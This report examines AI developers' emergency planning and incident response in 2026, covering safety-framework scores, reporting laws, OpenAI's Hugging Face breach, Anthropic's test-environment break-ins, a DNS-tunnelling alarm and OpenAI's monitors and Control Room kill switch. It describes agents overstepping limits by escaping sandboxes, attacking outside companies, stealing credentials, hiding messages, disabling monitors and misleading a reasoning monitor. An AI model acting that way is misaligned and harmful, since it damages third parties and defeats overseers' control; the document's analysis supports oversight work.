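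The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored each policy against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest total, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by doing what competitors already do. The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Combining the best governance practices would have earned 75 per cent, while the median company scored 20. This gap is the hardest to justify, because companies can take governance rules from other industries without waiting for research on AI.

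One criterion was whether a company has an executive responsible for risk. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 mentioned something similar, and the other eight companies got no credit. A company that has not decided who is responsible for risk in normal times will probably find it harder to decide during an emergency, although a risk executive is not the same as an incident commander.

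Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it writes. They judged whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They also used a standard that one of them had helped to propose, and a different standard would have given different percentages. Their finding about vague wording depends least on these choices, since anyone can check the wording.

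California's law may even encourage vagueness. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make fewer of them.

### Promises of drills

OpenAI (2023) planned for emergencies in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. It promised a fast-track process for risks that developed too quickly for the usual review. It also promised safety drills, recommended at least once a year, so that staff could practise default responses to foreseeable scenarios and test how well these held up under commercial pressure. A new Preparedness team would manage the drills.

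OpenAI makes no such promise in its Frontier Governance Framework, where it now describes its incident response. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI also disbanded the Preparedness team soon after disclosing the July 2026 attack. Another team may have taken over the drills, but a commitment is easier to track when a named team is responsible for it.

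Anthropic made a more detailed promise in October 2024, in the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It said it would develop procedures for three kinds of incident: a pause in training because a model had reached a threshold, a security incident involving a model's weights, and a serious way to bypass a released model's safeguards. It also said it would run exercises to make sure it was ready. These are reasonable scenarios to practise, but the trigger in all three is a test result or the actions of people outside the company, and none involves a model leaving its test environment on its own.

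The Future of Life Institute recorded only one of eight companies as reporting a live emergency drill: Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu. In the institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), Z.ai claims to have held at least one full live drill in the previous 12 months. It also claims to have a written emergency plan with a threshold for starting it, a named incident commander and a duty roster that covers every hour of the week. It says it can return a released model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and that it has tested this, including on models in internal use.

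On paper, that is closer to a nuclear plant's arrangements than anything the larger American companies have published. But the evidence is thin. Z.ai's answers repeat the survey's multiple-choice options almost word for word, so they show little more than which options it selected. The company has published no plan, and nobody outside it has described the drill. In the earlier survey of July 2025, which it answered as Zhipu, it selected all the same options except the drill, so it may have held its first drill between the two surveys.

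There is also reason to be careful with Z.ai's other answers. In July the company reported having published a safety framework, but METR's December list of twelve published policies includes none from Z.ai. METR may have used stricter criteria.

xAI claimed less in July. It said that it had tested withdrawing a model and restricting what a model could do, but did not tick the boxes for a drill, a written plan or a commander. In a sense this is a more informative answer, because the company admitted to gaps.

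A withdrawal time of 12 hours is also long by the standards of the other industries. It may be acceptable for a released model that gives bad medical advice, but an agent moving from one computer to another can do its damage in much less time.

### Rehearsing the aftermath

Some American companies have started holding exercises, though apparently on a different subject. On 9 October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely case was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, many people in the industry expected a major incident within six to twelve months.

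These executives were preparing mostly for the public and political backlash, and their planning centred on educating members of Congress, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI*. OpenAI told Axios that its teams discuss a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Some security specialists think the fears are exaggerated. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of AI agents taking over the internet "far-fetched".

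A company that rehearses the aftermath of an incident finds out whether its executives agree on what to tell Congress, which new laws they could accept and who will speak to the press. To rehearse containment, it would have to page the duty engineer without warning at three in the morning and time how long she takes to find the right machines, cancel the agent's passwords and confirm that no copies are still running. Only containment exercises shorten the time from detection to a safe state. OpenAI's teams "discuss" their scenarios, so its exercises seem to be tabletop exercises.

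Preparing for the aftermath is still worthwhile. Officials in Hawaii took more than half an hour to correct their false missile warning because they had not prepared a message. Lawmakers and regulators also tend to write rules soon after an accident, as the NRC did after Three Mile Island, and they will write better ones if they already understand the technology. But companies that put most of their effort into Congress are preparing for the part of an emergency when they have days to think.

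An earlier exercise was more technical. In June 2024, federal officials, AI companies and security firms ran their first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Participants said that such an attack would need different procedures from an ordinary hack. However, the scenario involved people attacking an AI system. If a model attacked someone else, the company would also have to stop its own product.

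### What the law requires

Until recently, developers could decide for themselves whether to tell anyone about a dangerous model. In the July 2025 survey, both OpenAI and xAI said they had no written policy of notifying an outside body when a model exceeded the level of risk they called unacceptable. Three sets of rules have begun to change this.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, in which they describe, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

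- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

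The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. A code of practice sets out one accepted way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report them. Their reports to the authorities must include the timeline, the harm, the part the model played, the root cause and what they have done in response. They must then send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, send a final report within 60 days after that, and keep the records for at least five years.

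New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, but it gives them less time to report an incident.

| Rule | Deadline for a first report | Does it require a response plan? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, but each large developer decides what is in it |
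| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Its incident rules cover tracking, documenting and reporting |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | It requires published safety protocols, on California's model |

California's law comes closest to requiring a plan for emergencies, but a developer can comply with a general description like OpenAI's. It does not require developers to name a commander, set a time limit for stopping a model or hold any drills. American nuclear plants must do the equivalent of all three, and inspectors observe their drills.

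The reporting deadlines also serve a different purpose from those in the nuclear industry. A nuclear plant's 15-minute notice gives local authorities a chance to protect people. A report that arrives after 15 days can help regulators find a pattern, or warn other developers of a flaw they may share, but it cannot help anyone contain the incident. Of these deadlines, only California's 24-hour one was written for harm that has not yet happened, and an agent working at machine speed could cause that harm long before the 24 hours are up.

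Some misalignment incidents fall outside the rules. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their own material. The EU code has deadlines for security breaches and for serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the incident fitted neither category cleanly. California's definition would also have been an awkward fit. The clause on loss of control would not apply because nobody died or was injured. The clause on deception would apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Yet an agent that escapes without doing harm is the kind of warning that nuclear plants report as an Unusual Event.

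### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

OpenAI had known about the wiki but chose not to disclose it. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. On 16 September 2026, it tried to address this gap in disclosure by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six incidents.

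Any OpenAI employee may now flag a possible misalignment incident. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what they still do not know and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and they decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it needs little further investigation, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify another company, have no fixed deadline.

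The framework covers behaviour that the laws do not. In one of the six cases, agents told to use only local files had trouble sharing them, so one agent uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link. No law would clearly have required a report on that. OpenAI said publicly that there was no industry-wide standard for such disclosures and that it hoped to start one, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. It was also working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

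The deadlines are voluntary, and the company that has to meet them also decides which track each case goes on. The deadlines are strictest for the incidents that matter least to outsiders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face urgently needed to know who was responsible. OpenAI said that case would have gone onto the track without a deadline, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

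## How did AI developers respond to the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to their test. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report that gives the time of each main event, so outsiders can follow the company's response almost hour by hour.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. OpenAI ran it with its usual safeguards switched off, on machines with no direct connection to the internet. The agents had access to a shared server that supplied software packages. They left messages for one another on this server and used flaws in it to reach the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that customers use.

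### The Hugging Face incident by date

The dates come from OpenAI's technical report, and the clock times are in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents write a file to a Hugging Face repository, their first confirmed write to an outside platform. Around this time an OpenAI team sees agents using the message board and the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test can continue |
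| 5–6 July | After agent traffic brings down the package server, OpenAI opens a security incident and rebuilds the server |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, through the rebuilt server |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert at 12:03. Staff begin stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
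| 20 July | OpenAI recognises the link, tells Hugging Face and blocks ExploitGym |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in public |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the research model's family |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Staff shut down one more checkpoint (a saved copy) from the same family |

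### Where the time went

The agents returned to the internet at 00:06 on 8 July and first extracted confidential data from one of Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July. OpenAI had about 76 hours to stop them before that extraction, but it took far longer.

| Phase | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | From the agents' return to the internet until the alert of 19 July | 11 days 12 hours |
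| Recognition | From Hugging Face's disclosure until OpenAI saw the link | 4 days |
| Decision | From the alert until staff began stopping test runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Execution | From then until staff shut down the remaining checkpoint | 10 days |

The intervals overlap, so adding them does not give the total time. Detection alone took 276 hours, more than three times as long as OpenAI had to act. Even an instant decision on 19 July would have come eight days too late to protect Hugging Face. Once inside its systems, the agents went from running code in one part to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

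A quicker decision on 19 July would still have protected OpenAI. That day the agents were attacking the company's own research systems, and they did much of the damage after the alert. At 14:43 they used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they controlled an underlying machine, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account. Staff began stopping the runs 49 minutes later. OpenAI has not said how much of the five and a half hours its staff spent investigating and how much waiting for a decision.

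The agents first wrote to an outside platform 54 days before the alert of 19 July, and OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong three times in between. Detection therefore looks like the main delay only if time is counted from 8 July.

### Three earlier warnings

In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled the July outage never learned of this.

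On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. The on-call staff correctly traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the package server to post messages to each other and to reach other systems. They then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

The staff's advice is easier to understand given that agents in ExploitGym are instructed to attack software, so a port sweep during the test can look like a sign that the test is working. The staff also seem not to have known that agents had gained administrator rights on the server the evening before. But they did know that the agents were using company infrastructure for something nobody had allowed, and they apparently had no rule requiring a particular response.

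On 5 July heavy agent traffic made a server unavailable, which at first looked like an ordinary fault. OpenAI's staff opened a security incident and found an unauthorised user account and plug-ins that could run commands. They concluded that an intruder had gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the flaw and told JFrog, the company that makes the software.

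This response would have been reasonable against a human hacker, who has to start again from outside after losing a password and a way in. But the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and the company restarted them on 7 July. Within about a day they had found another way onto the internet. By that afternoon they had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names.

The rebuild had wiped the old board but could not change what the research model had learned. The model had been partly trained while the board and the route to the internet were open, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. If staff had treated the agents as the source of the problem, they would have had reason to keep the tests off until someone examined the model.

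OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Its on-call staff had described the board eight days earlier, but the company failed to pass this information on. OpenAI adds that agents can behave in ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Its security staff followed their procedures for a compromised server, but, as at Three Mile Island, event-based procedures did not fit what was happening. A symptom-based rule, such as halting every run of a model whose agents had obtained access that nobody gave them, would have avoided the problem of classifying the incident.

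OpenAI also resumed its tests quickly, the day after the rebuilt server came online. By then it could explain how the agents had taken over the server, but it did not yet understand why they were working together. An American nuclear plant, by contrast, has to explain an unplanned shutdown before it restarts the reactor.

OpenAI admits that it missed chances. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says "should have". The second wording is a stronger admission, because a signal that only could have led to action may have been too faint for anyone to blame the people who missed it. Hindsight does make the signals look clearer than they were, but the staff on call on 27 June had worked out at the time what the agents were doing.

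Outsiders can check little of this. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an independent research firm, to analyse only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July. That period starts after the decisions of 27 June and 5 July and ends six days before OpenAI's alert. Their 91-page report mainly covers how the agents collaborated. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account of its conduct, which OpenAI checked with CrowdStrike, a security firm assisting its lawyers. The account is somewhat more credible because it includes the embarrassing decision of 27 June, which OpenAI could have left out.

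### Ten days to shut a model down

Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, in the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that had carried messages on the package server. Later that day they blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company and initially cut off all outgoing connections from the test machines. They also removed the package server from the test environment.

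OpenAI later explained that, beyond the test itself, it had paused its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the paused work item by item and let each item resume once the company judged it safe. This is slower than lifting the whole pause at once, but it ensures that someone looks at each case.

Finding every copy of the research model took longer. On 23 July staff reported that all work involving the model's family had stopped. Two days later OpenAI halted all training and use of the research model and its derivatives, and on 29 July staff shut down another checkpoint that was handling little traffic. The 23 July report was therefore wrong about at least one copy. A company that shuts down a model needs an independent way to confirm that no copy is still running, such as a search of all its machines, because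 the staff shutting it down may not know about a copy that someone else started.

To reach a safe state, responders had to switch off the agents and also clean up the stolen keys and hidden accounts they left behind. On 19 July, a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's then unreleased Astra, came across key material from earlier agent activity and used it to create a new administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

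The widest measures came later. By 19 August OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and was still holding back its largest planned training run, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company cited both the July incident and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, so it is unclear whether the incident alone would have led to the pause.

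### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face detected the attack long before OpenAI did. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. If the attack ended on 13 July, as OpenAI's timeline indicates, Hugging Face noticed it around when it began. Its staff replaced stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. They could shut the agents out of Hugging Face's systems, but the agents kept running at OpenAI for another six days.

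Hugging Face used an open-weight model from China (one that anyone can download and run on their own machines) to help with the forensic work. The company had reportedly had trouble using commercial AI models for it. This was probably because commercial developers block requests that look like hacking, and an investigator has to show the model the attacker's commands. Other companies could prepare by arranging access in advance to a model that will analyse an attack, and by testing it on old logs during a drill.

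Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. The company described an attack by an autonomous AI agent but could not say whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It reported access to limited internal datasets and service credentials, and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers. It added a detailed timeline on 27 July and on 30 July corrected what it had said about third parties, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Disclosing before every detail was settled meant that Hugging Face had to correct itself in public, but it also gave OpenAI a reason to call.

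OpenAI called Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July. Neither company yet suspected that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the attack. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again to ask it to cancel Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI had found among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package server.

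Each company held part of the evidence. If they had compared technical details on 17 July, they might have found the match three days earlier, before the agents broke into OpenAI's research systems on 19 July. A developer that hears of an attack by an unknown AI agent can also search its own logs without waiting for anyone to accuse it.

### Anthropic's test incidents

After OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic searched its logs and found three break-ins that nobody there had noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. The company began its review on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day, as soon as it saw signs that models might have reached the internet. It identified the three incidents on 24 July, told the affected organisations on 27 July and went public on 30 July.

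All three incidents happened in test environments run by Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests for AI developers. The models had to find hidden information in a simulated network. They were told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
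- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library for the programming language Python. Fifteen real systems installed it.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The fastest response in these cases came from PyPI, whose automatic security system removed the malicious package after about an hour. Anthropic had no live monitoring that would have caught the attacks, and the two victims it had reached by 30 July had not detected them either. The earliest of the three incidents, in April, went unnoticed for about three months.

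Detection had taken longer than first thought. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found test runs that its first search had missed. In one of them, a break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January had gone undetected for about seven months. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

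Anthropic also changed its mind about what kind of incident it had. In July it considered the break-ins closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. After a closer study it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away good evidence that the internet was real. It regretted making strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. The classification matters because a company can correct a faulty network setting and resume, whereas a fault in the model may cause the same behaviour in another environment. OpenAI had made a similar mistake when it repaired the server and then restarted the agents on 7 July.

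Anthropic paused work before this conclusion was reached. It stopped cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside partners, briefly stopped its own, and paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), both kinds of test and most training had resumed by 31 August, but some training tasks were still awaiting human review. The company admitted that its earlier security effort had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners.

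In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents (Casar, 2026). He also complained that it had not fully explained its internal rules on when staff must inform the leadership, the victims and the government. His first point is hard to dispute for the systems Anthropic had in July. The company has since built live monitors that reliably catch such behaviour in its own tests. But it also found that a second new set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor accepted the model's mistaken claim to be in a simulation.

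METR is to investigate these incidents on wider terms than OpenAI set. It may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are free to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR could therefore learn whether anyone saw a warning and did not act on it, which is one of the questions Casar says Anthropic did not answer.

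### The alarm of 20 September

By September OpenAI had expanded its monitoring, and an incident on 20 September tested it. A model in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues. Its search tool did not give it enough information, and the network blocked its attempts to use ordinary search engines. It then found a gap in DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. By hiding text in requests for addresses, it asked an outside chatbot for the capital of France and received the answer "Paris".

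DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a report by a Turkish technology site on OpenAI's findings, gives the times.

| Time | Event | Minutes since the outside reply |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | The model receives the chatbot's reply | 0 |
| 10:02 | Monitoring raises an alert of the highest priority | 12 |
| 10:05 | A person acknowledges the alert | 15 |
| 12:34 | The model's run ends | 164 |

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the early alert as a success because it let the team investigate while the training run was still going. That is fair for detection, which was more than a thousand times faster than in July, when the alert came eleven and a half days after the agents returned to the internet. The time from alert to stop only fell from 334 minutes to 152. The two incidents differ too much for an exact comparison,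 but almost all of the delay in September came after the alert.

The delay also exceeded the 30 minutes that OpenAI's new rule allows for ruling out a false alarm. This alarm was genuine, and the run continued for about two hours past that limit. The model sent the chatbot 18 questions after the first, 14 about its task and four about things like searching the web and finding other ways through the network. The model did little harm and never identified the author, but the responder who saw the alert at 10:05 could not have known it would turn out that way.

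OpenAI then did more than it had in early July. It paused training of its most capable models, and extended the pause to tests and most internal use with tools. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found ways to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found flaws in almost every internet-connected service that OpenAI had kept after the July incident for purposes such as logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

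OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It now trains its frontier models without internet access and intends to continue until it considers its safeguards adequate. In July, it had not tested its repairs thoroughly enough, and agents got past the rebuilt server within about a day of restarting. This time it attacked its own repairs before relying on them. But OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough, and it did not announce the restart until 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

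### Steps short of a full stop

On 27 June the on-call staff apparently saw only two options, stopping the test or letting it run. Stopping would have meant losing a test run, and the evidence seemed ambiguous, so they let it run. A tiered plan would have given them intermediate options. Its lowest tier, for example, might have required staff to tell the alignment team, save the agents' messages and remove the password that all agents shared on the package server. OpenAI removed that password on 5 July. Removing it in June would not have been enough by itself, because some agents already had administrator accounts, but staff might have found those accounts by investigating why the agents still had access.

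Higher tiers could depend on what an agent has done, regardless of why. A developer might stop a single run if the agent gained access that nobody had granted, every run of the same model if it reached the internet from a closed environment, and all similar tests if it made contact with an outside company's systems. Anthropic stopped all similar tests on 23 July, within hours of opening its transcripts. Under these rules, OpenAI would have stopped the research model in late May, when a team saw its agents on the internet, if that team had known the rule and had the authority to apply it.

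The cases also differ in how sure people were before they acted. Anthropic stopped its tests when it knew only that models "may have accessed the internet", and confirmed the incidents the next day. On 19 July OpenAI's staff likewise began stopping ExploitGym before they knew of any link with Hugging Face. On 20 September a confirmed, top-priority alarm did not lead to a prompt stop. A prompt stop therefore required someone who was awake to read the alarm and was able and willing to end the run before the investigation was complete.

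### Telling the people affected

OpenAI's public disclosure of one incident helped uncover others, at Anthropic and at OpenAI itself, in test environments that nobody had suspected. The disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from a misconfigured test, and that one had exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target.

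Anthropic notified the victims of its first three incidents three days after identifying the incidents, a period that included a weekend. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it recognised the link, nine days after the breach began. In both cases most of the delay came before the company knew what had happened, so a strict reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have made little difference. It would matter more for a developer that knew about an incident and didn't report it.

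The response may have been slower in the case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. AI agents reportedly gained access to a Medicare portal in June 2026, and the Australian government reportedly did not hear of it from the developer until September. If those dates are right, the agency lost at least two months in which it could have checked its own records, closed the security gap and looked for signs that others had used it. If the developer learned of the access only in September, better monitoring would have helped most, but if it knew in July, someone should have had the duty to call the agency then.

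OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of them presumably did not know about it. The reporting laws have gaps, so for now much of this disclosure depends on the companies' willingness to make it.

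## How can an AI developer stop a model within minutes?

In the incident of 20 September 2026, OpenAI's alarm went off within minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Since August, the company has been changing how staff interpret an alarm and then end a run.

### From the alarm to the page

If an agent in a training run finds a gap in its sandbox at night, software has to detect this first, because nobody can read everything that thousands of agents write. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites Reuters interviews with people familiar with OpenAI's training, who said that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data.

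In the system OpenAI described on 29 October, an AI reviewer examines the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use. In training runs of the most capable models, it does this at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. A long turn can delay the review, so OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart.

If the reviewer finds something suspicious, a second AI system investigates. It can read the agent's whole history and, for sensitive work, compare it with network logs. If it concludes that someone may need to intervene, it pages staff. A high-priority page typically reaches the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the first alert, NDTV Profit reports, and some critical alerts also pause the work automatically while people investigate.

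These measures help only where monitoring is switched on. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running on the cybersecurity tests from which agents escaped in July. Since August it has required them for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitors need roughly 20 per cent of the computing power that the monitored models use to produce output.

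The reviewer works alongside the training run without holding it up, so it flags an agent's behaviour only after it has happened, and the agent can keep working until someone or something stops it. OpenAI leaves the agent's reward unchanged when the reviewer flags its behaviour, because a model that lost reward for revealing bad intentions might learn to hide them.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

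Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes two 30-minute periods in OpenAI's rule. The company aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot do so "conclusively", OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This is stop by default, where work halts unless someone shows in time that the alarm is false. Work therefore also halts when staff are unsure. On 27 June, the on-call staff had just found a problem but let the test continue. Under this rule, they would have had to show that nothing was wrong to keep it running.

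The half-hour limits how long staff can remain unsure, but they don't have to wait that long to act. OpenAI lets the staff it pages end an experiment immediately, so they can stop it first and investigate afterwards. This makes sense whenever a pause would cause little disruption.

The rule still relies on people to notice that the half-hour is over, and on 20 September the run continued well past it. In August OpenAI was working on software that would end an evaluation if the staff it paged did not respond within a short time. That would help if everyone were asleep, but if acknowledging the page counted as a response, it would not have helped on 20 September, because somebody acknowledged the page almost at once.

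A better timer would keep running after the acknowledgement and stop the work at 30 minutes unless a named person had entered a reason for continuing. It would also leave a record for whoever reviews the decision. However, a responder who is close to understanding the problem might lose the run, so the timer should pause the work in a way that lets staff resume it.

Software that waits for an alarm also needs a way to check that the alarm is working. Reuters' sources said that models had shut down monitoring systems during earlier tests. A developer can have the monitor send a signal every minute and treat a missing signal as a trigger, much as nuclear plants treat the loss of their instruments.

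### Control Room

Once someone has decided to stop a model, the developer needs a technical way to do it. On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that gives research jobs permission to use a model and can withdraw that permission. A job might be a training experiment, an evaluation or a large data-processing task. The process has four steps.

1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code asks Control Room for an identification number and links the job to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is acceptably safe.
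2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends a request with this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. If it does, the model produces its output.
4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the number as stopped and refuses permission from then on.

OpenAI can take up to 35 seconds to stop a model's output after the order is given, according to the company's announcement, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions, which OpenAI needs because of the volume of requests. The company is trying to eliminate the delay.

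OpenAI put the switch in the inference engine because researchers write their own job code and change it often. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the engines have fewer and more uniform request paths. The switch therefore works even if a researcher forgets to include a stop command, because the job must send the engine a request to get any more output from the model.

If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse every request until it is back, a design engineers call "fail-closed". At launch this applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI intended to extend it to its other research within days, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a report by the Russian-language news site The Insider. A person or AI agent that disables Control Room therefore stops the models instead of letting them run without it. However,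 an ordinary software fault in Control Room can also stop research.

Control Room might also have shortened the ten days that OpenAI needed in July to find every running copy of its research model. A forgotten copy cannot produce output without permission if the engine running it is set up to request permission. OpenAI says it continually checks for models running outside the system. Control Room could not stop a stolen copy on somebody else's computers, because that copy would run without requesting permission and would not receive Control Room's orders.

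Another limit is that the order stops the model but not the job's own code, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains. If an agent has already started a program that copies files to another computer, that program may keep running. Responders then also have to cut the network connection or freeze the machine.

The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order, so a faster switch would have made little difference on 20 September if staff spent most of the delay deciding. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system and no figures for how often it has stopped a job or how often the alarm was false.

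### Where half an hour is enough

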